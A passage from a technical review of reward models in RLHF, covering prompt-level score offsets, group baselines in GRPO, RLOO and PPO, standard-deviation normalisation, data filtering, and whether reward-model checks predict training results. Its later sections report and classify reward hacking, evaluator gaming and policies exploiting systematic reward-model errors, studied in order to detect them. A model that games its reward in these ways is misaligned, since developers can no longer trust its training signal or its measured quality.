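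In most of these cases, the small or noisy differences within each prompt do more harm than the offset. Subtracting 4 from every score for A and adding 2 to every score for B would not change the RLOO or GRPO advantages. It would help PPO by leaving the value function less to learn and undoing the compression, but it wouldn't make the 0.1 gap more reliable. Removing an offset also doesn't correct preferences that vary with the prompt, such as the bonus Demir and colleagues found for responses scored under the prompt that produced them.

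### Baselines from the same prompt

The most direct repair is to sample several responses to each prompt and subtract their mean reward, as RLOO and GRPO do. This exactly removes any offset the prompt adds to all its responses and needs no value function, but it requires extra responses. In experiments by Xiong and colleagues with a 7-billion-parameter policy, GRPO averaged 56.3 per cent on mathematics benchmarks and PPO averaged 52.5. With a 3-billion-parameter policy, GRPO averaged 28.4 and PPO 26.9. The rewards came from an automatic checker, so the results support group baselines in general, but the experiments didn't test them against large offsets from a learned reward model.

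Group baselines also introduce errors. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that, in groups with both right and wrong answers, GRPO underestimates the advantage of a correct response on hard prompts and overestimates it on easy ones. If the policy answers a prompt correctly 5 per cent of the time, a correct response has an advantage of 4.36 when calculated with the true mean and standard deviation, but GRPO can give it at most 1.73 in a mixed group of four. At a success rate of 95 per cent, the true advantage is 0.23, but GRPO gives at least 0.58 in such a group. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales this bias without removing it, while using larger groups reduces it.

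Teams that use PPO can compute a baseline before training instead. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sampled several responses to each training prompt from the starting policy and scored them with the reward model. During PPO, they subtracted the prompt's mean score from the score of each new response, which cancels any offset that the prompt adds to both.

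In tests with the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy to ordinary PPO more often than the reverse on all four sets of prompts, by margins of 7 to 27 percentage points, though it declared a tie in roughly half to two thirds of comparisons. When people judged the comparisons where GPT-4 had declared a tie or given inconsistent verdicts, the margins were 6 to 28 points.

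Shen and colleagues attribute the gains partly to a penalty on uncertain scores. But subtracting a number fixed in advance for each prompt can't change which policy is optimal, so the gains more likely come from lower noise and from the way PPO rescales rewards. Their code divided rewards by a running standard deviation. If a share S of the variance lies between prompts, removing the prompt averages first multiplies that standard deviation by √(1 − S), so the rescaled differences between responses grow relative to the drift penalty. With S = 0.75, the differences double. On prompts A and B, they grow 42-fold. Running ordinary PPO with a smaller β would show how much of the benefit comes from this rescaling.

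Reference scores also go out of date. As the policy improves, most of its responses score above the reference mean, and the value function has to learn the remaining difference. A group baseline avoids this because it uses the current policy's responses.

### Learning the offset while training the reward model

In *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built the correction into the reward model. They focused on requests for a particular format, such as a poem, diary entry or advertisement. If the training data contain only responses in the requested format, a reward model may learn to give one format high scores whatever format the prompt requests. In one example, a user asked for an advertising slogan about healthy eating, and an ordinary reward model ranked a technical article (−3.01) above a real advertisement (−3.15).

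Their method adds a second output, C, at the last token of the prompt, and trains it to predict the average score of the responses. The extra loss for each preference pair is

η · [ ( r(x, y⁺) − C )² + ( r(x, y⁻) − C )² ]

PPO then uses r − C as the reward. With the corrected reward model, the advertisement ranked above the article.

C depends only on the prompt, so subtracting it lowers both scores by the same amount and can't change their ranking. The new ranking must come from the extra loss, which changed what the reward model learned. That loss also pulls both scores towards C, and therefore towards each other. When C lies halfway between them, the loss equals η/2 times the squared margin. With η = 0.05, the value used in the main experiments, the combined loss for a pair with an undisputed label is lowest at a margin of about 2.1, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss alone would keep widening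 the margin. The repair may therefore shrink the score differences that the policy needs.

The results were mixed. The table compares 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policies after PPO with each reward model, then lists the reward models' accuracy.

| Measure | Ordinary reward model | With the template correction |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 29.5 | 31.6 |
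| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 31.7 | 31.0 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 36.6 | 38.5 |
| MT-Bench (conversation) | 3.09 | 2.98 |
| Reward-model accuracy, ordinary chat pairs | 89.7% | 74.0% |

The fall of almost 16 points in the last row is large for pairs that most reward models rank easily. A version that also corrected for length did better, with 3.67 on MT-Bench and a chat accuracy of 88.2 per cent, but because it combined two changes, the gain can't be credited to the template correction. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints lower the reward model's accuracy. Subtracting C is unnecessary for RLOO and GRPO because the group mean already removes it.

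### Whether to divide by the group's standard deviation

Without the division by the standard deviation, GRPO no longer magnifies tiny score differences. Liu and colleagues proposed this change in 2025 as part of a variant called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", which also drops the division by length. The difference of 0.1 for prompt A then stays at 0.1, so prompts with larger score differences have more influence on the update.

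Their objection was that the division gives too much weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the policy. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates the weight exactly for answers that are either right or wrong. If the policy succeeds with probability p, GRPO weights a small improvement by

1 / √( p (1 − p) )

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards, which gives the prompt a weight of 2 at a success rate of 50 per cent and about 10 at 1 or 99 per cent. Dr. GRPO gives every prompt a weight of 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, adds that dividing by a very small standard deviation can make the gradients unstable.

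Later evidence is mixed. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained policies against a learned reward model and dropped the division because it amplifies noise in continuous scores. Their 8-billion-parameter policy won 55.2 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 48.7 per cent for a GRPO policy. However, they also rewarded responses for differing from one another, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the division.

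*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) isolates the effect of dropping the division, on a task where the policy learns to express its uncertainty accurately. The change raised results by 0.06 on average, on a measure where two earlier methods scored about 0.67.

The best evidence for keeping the division by each group's standard deviation comes from *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which trained policies on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. For a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, this division beat both no division and division by a single value for the whole batch. The advantage appeared in the middle of training, when the variances of different prompts had diverged. With 7 billion parameters, the three versions were statistically indistinguishable. Xiong and colleagues,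 who also used checked answers, found that the division added little once they had removed groups in which every response received the same reward.

Ge and colleagues explain the benefit of dividing by the standard deviation through curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the policy changes. They prove, for a simplified policy, that a prompt's curvature is at most proportional to the variance of its rewards. The policy can therefore take a larger step on a low-variance prompt, and the division provides one. Their convergence bound for GRPO is better than the one for plain REINFORCE when the average within-prompt standard deviation is below 0.4. For right-or-wrong rewards, that average is at most 0.5.

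That argument assumes exact gradients and rewards without errors. When a checker marks one answer in a hundred as correct, the variance is low, but the correct answer is still better. When a learned reward model gives four answers nearly the same score, the gaps may be noise, and a larger step would amplify that noise. The division is therefore easier to defend for checked answers than for learned scores.

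One compromise is to add the noise level to the divisor, where many implementations already add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. If harmless edits move the scores by 0.06, adding 0.06 lowers the top advantage for prompt A from 1.41 to 0.77, but only to 1.30 for a prompt with scores of 5, 4, 3 and 4. Another option is to subtract each group's mean and then divide by the standard deviation of all the resulting differences in the batch. This keeps the overall scale steady and still gives more weight to prompts with larger differences. Dividing before subtracting the group means would bring back the compression seen with PPO.

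### Retraining the reward model

A baseline cannot add information to the scores, so if the differences within prompts are mostly noise, the reward model needs better training data. Pairs of similar responses from the current policy are the most direct source, and experiments by Razin and colleagues support this approach.

Training on ratings instead of preference pairs fixes the offset, but its effect on ranking is less certain. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained three versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model on groups of four rated responses. One version had to match each prompt's average rating, another had to match the average from a different prompt, and the third had no target for the average. The version without a target ranked responses within a prompt slightly more accurately than the one with correct averages, at 76.1 per cent against 75.3. When they repeated the experiment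 on HelpSteer2 pairs, the result reversed, at 65.0 per cent against 68.1. A team that only compares responses to the same prompt therefore has no clear reason to switch to ratings just to fix the offset.

### Why the same repair can harm data selection

Developers also use reward models to filter datasets, for example by keeping the best 30 per cent of responses for supervised training. Filtering compares responses to different prompts, so subtracting each prompt's average score changes which responses are kept. If a developer keeps the top four of the eight responses to A and B, the raw scores select all four responses to A. If the developer subtracts each prompt's average first, the best response to B ties with the best response to A. Subtracting the averages improves the selection if the six-point gap was an artefact, but worsens it if the answers to A really were better.

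Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested subtracting a baseline for each prompt, using 378 HelpSteer prompts with four rated responses each. The baseline was the mean score of twelve separately generated responses to the same prompt. They then selected the 454 highest-scoring rated responses, with and without the subtraction. Selecting by raw scores gave an average helpfulness of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for a random choice. The subtraction lowered that average by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six main reward models, even though it preserved every ranking within a prompt.

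Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the largest loss. Subtracting the reference means from its scores replaced half of the responses it selected. The new responses had an average rating of 2.65, compared with 3.31 for those they replaced. Across the six models, the corrected scores selected 29 to 102 fewer responses from the third of prompts with the best-rated answers. The subtraction had removed real differences in quality along with any artefacts.

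The loss appeared whether 10 or 70 per cent of the responses were kept. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 as judges, the loss was 0.10 and 0.22 points, respectively. On IFEval, which tests whether responses obey explicit instructions, the share of selected responses that passed fell by 6 to 11 percentage points. The one exception was ArmoRM on a set of news summaries, where the change was close to zero. Subtracting only part of the reference mean didn't help either. The best fraction to subtract, chosen on half of the prompts, was almost always zero.

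It is less clear how much correcting the scores matters for a model trained on the selected data. In a preliminary experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fine-tuned models on data filtered with either raw or corrected scores and found no difference between them. Until larger tests exist, a team that uses one reward model for both filtering and reinforcement learning can filter with the raw scores and subtract prompt baselines only when computing advantages.

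## How well do these checks predict the outcome of training?

Of the checks described so far, only within-prompt variance has been compared directly with training results across several reward models. Most of the other evidence is about ordinary pairwise accuracy, which predicts fairly well how good a reward model is at picking the best of several responses, but predicts the results of reinforcement learning less well.

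### How researchers test a predictor

Studies usually measure several reward models, train the same starting policy against each with the same settings, and correlate the measurement with the policy's improvement. Every data point requires a full training run, so the studies are small. Most also use another reward model, rather than human ratings, to compute the "true" reward.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same preference data, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model took a turn as the true reward while the other nine served as imperfect copies, which gave 90 pairs. The team then trained a policy against every model, using PPO without a drift penalty, and also tried best-of-N sampling. Their measure of success for each pair was

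(gain in true reward when training on the copy) / (gain in true reward when training on the true reward)

Suppose the starting policy has a true reward of 1.0. If training on the true reward raises it to 3.0 and training on the copy raises it to 2.2, training on the copy achieves 1.2/2.0, or 60 per cent, of the possible gain.

The 90 pairs come from only ten models, so they hold much less information than 90 independent experiments. The models also differ only in their flipped labels, whereas real reward models differ in data, size and architecture.

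*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) raises a broader objection to judging a reward model by the policy it trains, because the result also depends on the algorithm, the policy's architecture, the computing budget and other training settings. If human approval supplies both the training signal and the final evaluation, both can also miss the same faults.

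### Accuracy predicts selection better than training

Three later studies used more varied reward models. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had nine reward models score 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. They used the scores to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preferred and rejected responses without computing advantages. People then cast 12,190 votes on the resulting policies in Chatbot Arena.

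In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder benchmark. On most questions, the reward model has to find the one good response among four. They compared benchmark scores with best-of-16 results for 113 reward models and with PPO results for 17. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) used RLOO to train four policies with 1 to 3 billion parameters against 13 reward models each, with three runs per combination. They used ArmoRM's scores as the true reward.

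| Study | Reward models | Use of the scores | Correlation of accuracy with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-N | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | 0.61 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | 0.77 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Rough signal among weak models, then a plateau |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 for each of 4 policies | RLOO | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |

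The figures are not strictly comparable, because Wen's and Shang's teams correlated rankings and the other two correlated values. Still, both teams that tried selection and PPO with the same reward models found accuracy a more useful predictor for selection than for PPO. Razin and colleagues showed that the spacing of the scores matters for reinforcement learning but not for best-of-N. Reinforcement learning also moves the policy towards responses that the accuracy test may not cover.

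The correlation of 0.77 is uncertain because it comes from only nine reward models, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also chose accuracy as the best of many measures, which may have inflated the correlation. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the human votes. Four of the nine trained policies scored slightly below the untrained one, although the gaps were within the margin of error.

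Their experiment also can't test whether score spread matters. DPO trained on only the top-ranked response and a randomly chosen lower-ranked one, so shrinking every score by a factor of 1,000, or adding the same offset to all of a prompt's scores, would have produced the same training data.

### What makes an accuracy test more informative

How well accuracy predicts training results depends on which responses are paired. When Wen and colleagues built test pairs from different parts of the quality range, PPO results correlated best with accuracy on pairs of a high-ranking and a middling response, while best-of-N results correlated best with accuracy on pairs of a middling and a poor response. This is the closest evidence on pairs of very good and very bad responses, and it suggests that such pairs are too easy for accuracy on them to predict how far a PPO run will get.

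How well accuracy predicts training results also depends on the test prompts. The link between accuracy and PPO results weakened as Wen's team replaced more of the test prompts with paraphrases. Shang and colleagues likewise found accuracy on RewardBench 2 much less predictive than accuracy on examples from the policy's training set. Taking the responses from the policy itself made less difference. When Wen's team did this, the correlation with PPO results rose from 0.61 to 0.65, which is within the noise, and the correlation with best-of-N results fell.

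Scoring five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation with PPO results from 0.64 to between 0.66 and 0.69, depending on the measure. But with a fixed annotation budget, the extra responses brought no significant benefit for PPO.

The same experiments also tested calibration, or whether a margin of a given size corresponds to the right level of agreement. Calibration error had almost no correlation with PPO results (0.06). A badly calibrated scale may therefore be harmless in itself, at least when there is no drift penalty, since the strength of that penalty would depend on the scale.

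Shang and colleagues tried to make accuracy a better predictor by ignoring errors that are unlikely to matter in training. Suppose the policy's responses to a prompt score 2.0 on average, and the reward model gives 1.2 to the better response in a test pair and 1.5 to the worse. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error. But both scores are below the average, so both responses have negative advantages and training will usually make both less likely. Leaving out such errors usually improved the correlation with the true gain, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

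### Equal accuracy, different results

If all errors were random, the score would be true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, as in the earlier example of top-scoring responses. Let d be the share of the score's variance that comes from true quality, so that any rise in the score brings d times that rise in true quality. Wen and colleagues calculated the link between d and pairwise accuracy numerically, but it also has an exact form:

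accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√d) / π

An accuracy of 60 per cent corresponds to a d of 0.10, 75 per cent to 0.50, and 90 per cent to 0.90. Real reward models departed from this curve. Heavier selection by the imperfect copies hardly lowered true quality when one model served as the true reward, but with another, true quality eventually fell for nearly all the copies, including some with similar accuracy. Random noise would only slow the gains, so a fall suggests that the copies make systematic errors that selection can exploit.

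In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues compared two generative reward models, which are language models that write out their reasoning before choosing between responses.

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Correct HelpSteer3 choices with an unsound reason | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Quality of the trained policy | Kept improving | Collapsed |

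Both runs trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy, and the reward rose steadily in both. Neither the accuracy figures nor the reward curves would have revealed the difference. A reason counts as unsound if the model chose the right response but gave a superficial reason, such as its bullet points, when the reference explanation was based on the response's content. A third language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote most of the reference explanations and judged whether the model's reasons matched them.

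A comparison of two reward models isn't enough to show that unsound reasons caused the collapse, and a model's written explanation may not reflect what determined its choice. Lai and colleagues also report better policies after training reward models to give sound reasons, which strengthens the case. If a judge explains its choices, reading its reasons as well on a few dozen pairs takes little extra work.

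### A policy can stall under a perfect reward model

The theory in Shang and colleagues' paper describes a stall that no ranking test would predict. Suppose a prompt has one excellent response with a reward of 1, one mediocre response with a reward of 0.8, and many bad responses with a reward of −1 each. The policy writes the excellent response 0.1 per cent of the time and the mediocre one 10 per cent of the time, so its average reward is −0.818.

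If a policy has a separate adjustable number for each response, the gradient for that number is the response's probability times its advantage. The gradient is 0.001 × 1.818 for the excellent response and 0.1 × 1.618 for the mediocre one, which is 89 times larger. The policy therefore moves towards the mediocre response first. Once it produces that response nearly every time, the gradient almost vanishes and the excellent response stays rare. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the excellent response is rare enough at the start.

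Measuring within-prompt variance only on the starting policy would miss this. The variance is 0.295 at the start, which looks healthy, but falls to about 0.003 once the policy writes the mediocre response 99.9 per cent of the time and bad ones otherwise. Measuring again at later checkpoints would show the drop but not its cause.

Wrongly giving the mediocre response a reward of −1 would speed up training here, because the policy would move straight to the excellent one. The proof assumes exact gradients, a single prompt and responses that share no features. If the mediocre and excellent responses resemble each other, learning one can help the policy learn the other.

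Higher variance can even accompany a worse result. In a related experiment, Shang and colleagues used GRPO to train a small policy to satisfy two formatting constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the policy sometimes learned only that one if it received half the reward for each constraint, but it learned both if it was rewarded only for satisfying both together.

Suppose the policy meets the easier constraint half the time and both constraints 1 per cent of the time, but never the harder one alone. The within-prompt variance is 0.0675 if meeting one constraint earns half marks, and 0.0099 if the reward is all-or-nothing. The variance check would therefore favour half marks by a factor of almost seven. In other cases partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so neither design is always safer.

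### Matching the reward model to the policy

Malik and colleagues started their PPO runs from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that had received only supervised fine-tuning. It averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a version trained with DPO on similar preference data averaged 60.3. PPO reached about the DPO level with every well-matched reward model that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on RewardBench 2. A gap of almost 19 points on the benchmark therefore had little effect on the trained policy.

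The policy performed significantly worse when the reward model came from a different starting model, such as Llama Instruct, or had learned from different prompts than those used in PPO. The starting model had the larger effect, and some of the highest-scoring reward models on the benchmark barely helped the policy. A weaker drift penalty did not close the gap.

Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should copy the recipe of a leading reward model and apply it to their own starting model instead of downloading the finished one. The experiment used one policy and did not show why a reward model from a different lineage was harmful. One plausible reason is that such a reward model separates this policy's responses less well, which could be tested by measuring how much its scores vary among responses to the same prompt. The advice to match lineages applies to the reward model used for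 training, not to one used as an independent cross-check.

### Judges that agree overall and still choose badly

Teams often validate a judge by correlating its scores with reference ratings over a whole dataset, but this can overstate how well the judge compares responses to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated with the reference ratings at 0.47 overall but only 0.27 within prompts.

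The gap follows from the way the two kinds of agreement combine. If S_J and S_R are the between-prompt shares of the judge's scores and the reference ratings, then

overall r = √(S_J · S_R) · r_between + √((1 − S_J)(1 − S_R)) · r_within

The shares were 0.74 and 0.81, so r_between is about 0.53. This makes the first term 0.41 and the second only 0.06. A judge with the same average score for each prompt could have had an overall correlation of 0.41 even if it ranked the responses to each prompt at random.

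Landesberg measured a judge's practical effect by its recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that it achieves. If four responses have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random choice averages 0.74 and a perfect one gets 0.90, so a recovery of 21 per cent means an average of about 0.78. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0 per cent, and it picked the best response 31.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance.

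Ties were a large part of the problem. The judge used only about 20 different scores and gave both responses the same score in 67 per cent of pairs. On a separate set of 7,000 pairs, asking it to compare the two responses directly cut ties from 60 to 4 per cent and raised recovery from 21 to 61 per cent. That set included 500 pairs with a deliberately bad response, which inflates the recovery figure. The improvement was less consistent when the judge had to choose among four responses on a limited budget.

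Landesberg did not train any policies, but RLOO and GRPO discard the between-prompt agreement that raised the overall correlation. A judge validated only by that correlation could therefore still give a policy very little to learn from. Subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores before correlating them removes the between-prompt agreement. Direct comparisons between responses are harder to use in training, because comparing every pair in a group of eight takes 28 judgements.

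### Telling a stall from other failures

Testing whether a check predicts stalls requires a clear definition of a stall. *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) classifies the change between two saved checkpoints by whether the learned reward and an external judge's score rose, fell or stayed level. The study used policies about the size of GPT-2 and 64 prompts.

| Label | Learned reward | Judge's score | Checkpoint changes, tolerance near zero | Checkpoint changes, tolerance 0.1 |
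|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable alignment | Up | Up | 7 | 1 |
| Reward hacking | Up | Down | 4 | 0 |
| Optimisation collapse | Down | Down | 5 | 1 |
| Proxy under-alignment | Down | Up | 6 | 0 |
| Conservative stagnation | Level | Level | 0 | 18 |
| Mixed | Only one of them level | Only one of them level | 9 | 11 |

If changes of up to 0.1 are treated as level, the number of stagnating transitions rises from 0 to 18 out of 31. Whether training counts as stalled therefore depends partly on this tolerance, which should be based on the noise in the scores. If the judge's score for a single prompt typically changes by 1.5 points between checkpoints, the average change over 64 prompts has a standard error of about 0.19, so changes smaller than about 0.4 are hard to distinguish from no change. The learned reward needs its own tolerance because it uses a different scale.

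Averages can also hide what happens to individual prompts. Of 1,920 single-prompt transitions, 748 counted as stagnation even with a tolerance of 0.00000001 for changes in reward, probably because the policy wrote the same response at both checkpoints. Another 127 counted as reward hacking, including some in runs whose averages showed none.

The labels don't use drift from the starting model, so they can't distinguish a policy that hardly moves from one that moves without direction. A separate label, evaluator gaming, marks transitions in which a second judge's scores moved in the opposite direction from the first's. This happened in 14 of the 31 checkpoint transitions, which is a reason not to diagnose a stall from one judge's average score.

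Abahana also trained a simple model to predict reward hacking on a prompt before the next checkpoint, using signals such as earlier scores, response length and drift. The model caught 79 per cent of cases, but only about one in six of its warnings was correct. The same prompts and runs appeared in its training and test data, so it may do worse on new ones. Abahana did not train it to predict stagnation, and its inputs did not include extreme pairs, within-prompt variance or prompt swaps.

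### Which checks have been tested

| Check | Closest evidence from training | Not tested in these studies |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme pairs | OpenAI's accidental run with a reversed reward | Whether pass rates predict gains among working reward models |
| Within-prompt variance | Razin and colleagues: a strong link with early gains in reward, a less reliable one with quality | Any cut-off that predicts a stall |
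| Margins and shape of the histogram | Hong and colleagues: a changed training loss gave better policies, but altered several properties at once | Margin size or shape as a predictor |
| Between-prompt share | Shen and colleagues: subtracting prompt averages helped PPO, but also rescaled the rewards | The share as a predictor |
| Prompt swaps | Demir and colleagues: a policy became less even-handed under a reward model with a demographic bias | The size of the swap penalty as a predictor |

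Checking a reward model on extreme pairs is meant to catch rare, severe faults, so a low correlation with training results would not be a serious objection. If every working reward model ranks 98 to 100 per cent of the pairs correctly, their scores vary too little to show much correlation with anything. The value of the check depends on how often severe faults occur and how much computing time an early warning saves, but none of these studies measured either.

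The other checks may only reflect general quality. A careful team is likely to have good preference data, correct formatting and clear margins, so a correlation between margins and training success would not show that the margins helped. A fair test changes one property while keeping the ranking of responses the same. Razin and colleagues did this for score spread by compressing the scores of a perfectly accurate reward model, which slowed training.

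The same method would work for prompt offsets. A team could add a random constant to each prompt's scores and train with both PPO and RLOO. The algebra predicts slower learning under PPO and no change under RLOO, but none of these studies includes that experiment.

Thresholds are unlikely to transfer between projects, because the results depend on the policy, the prompts and the scale of the scores. Expressing a margin in units of noise or within-prompt standard deviation corrects for scale, but not for the policy or prompts. Comparing the results with those from an earlier successful run is more useful, if that run used the same policy and prompts and was measured at the same stage of training.

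A stall can also cause a failed check, because low variance in the scores may mean only that the policy has learned everything the reward model can distinguish. Developers can test for this by scoring saved responses from the starting policy alongside current ones. If the scores separate the early responses well and agree with independent ratings, the reward model was useful for the first part of the run.
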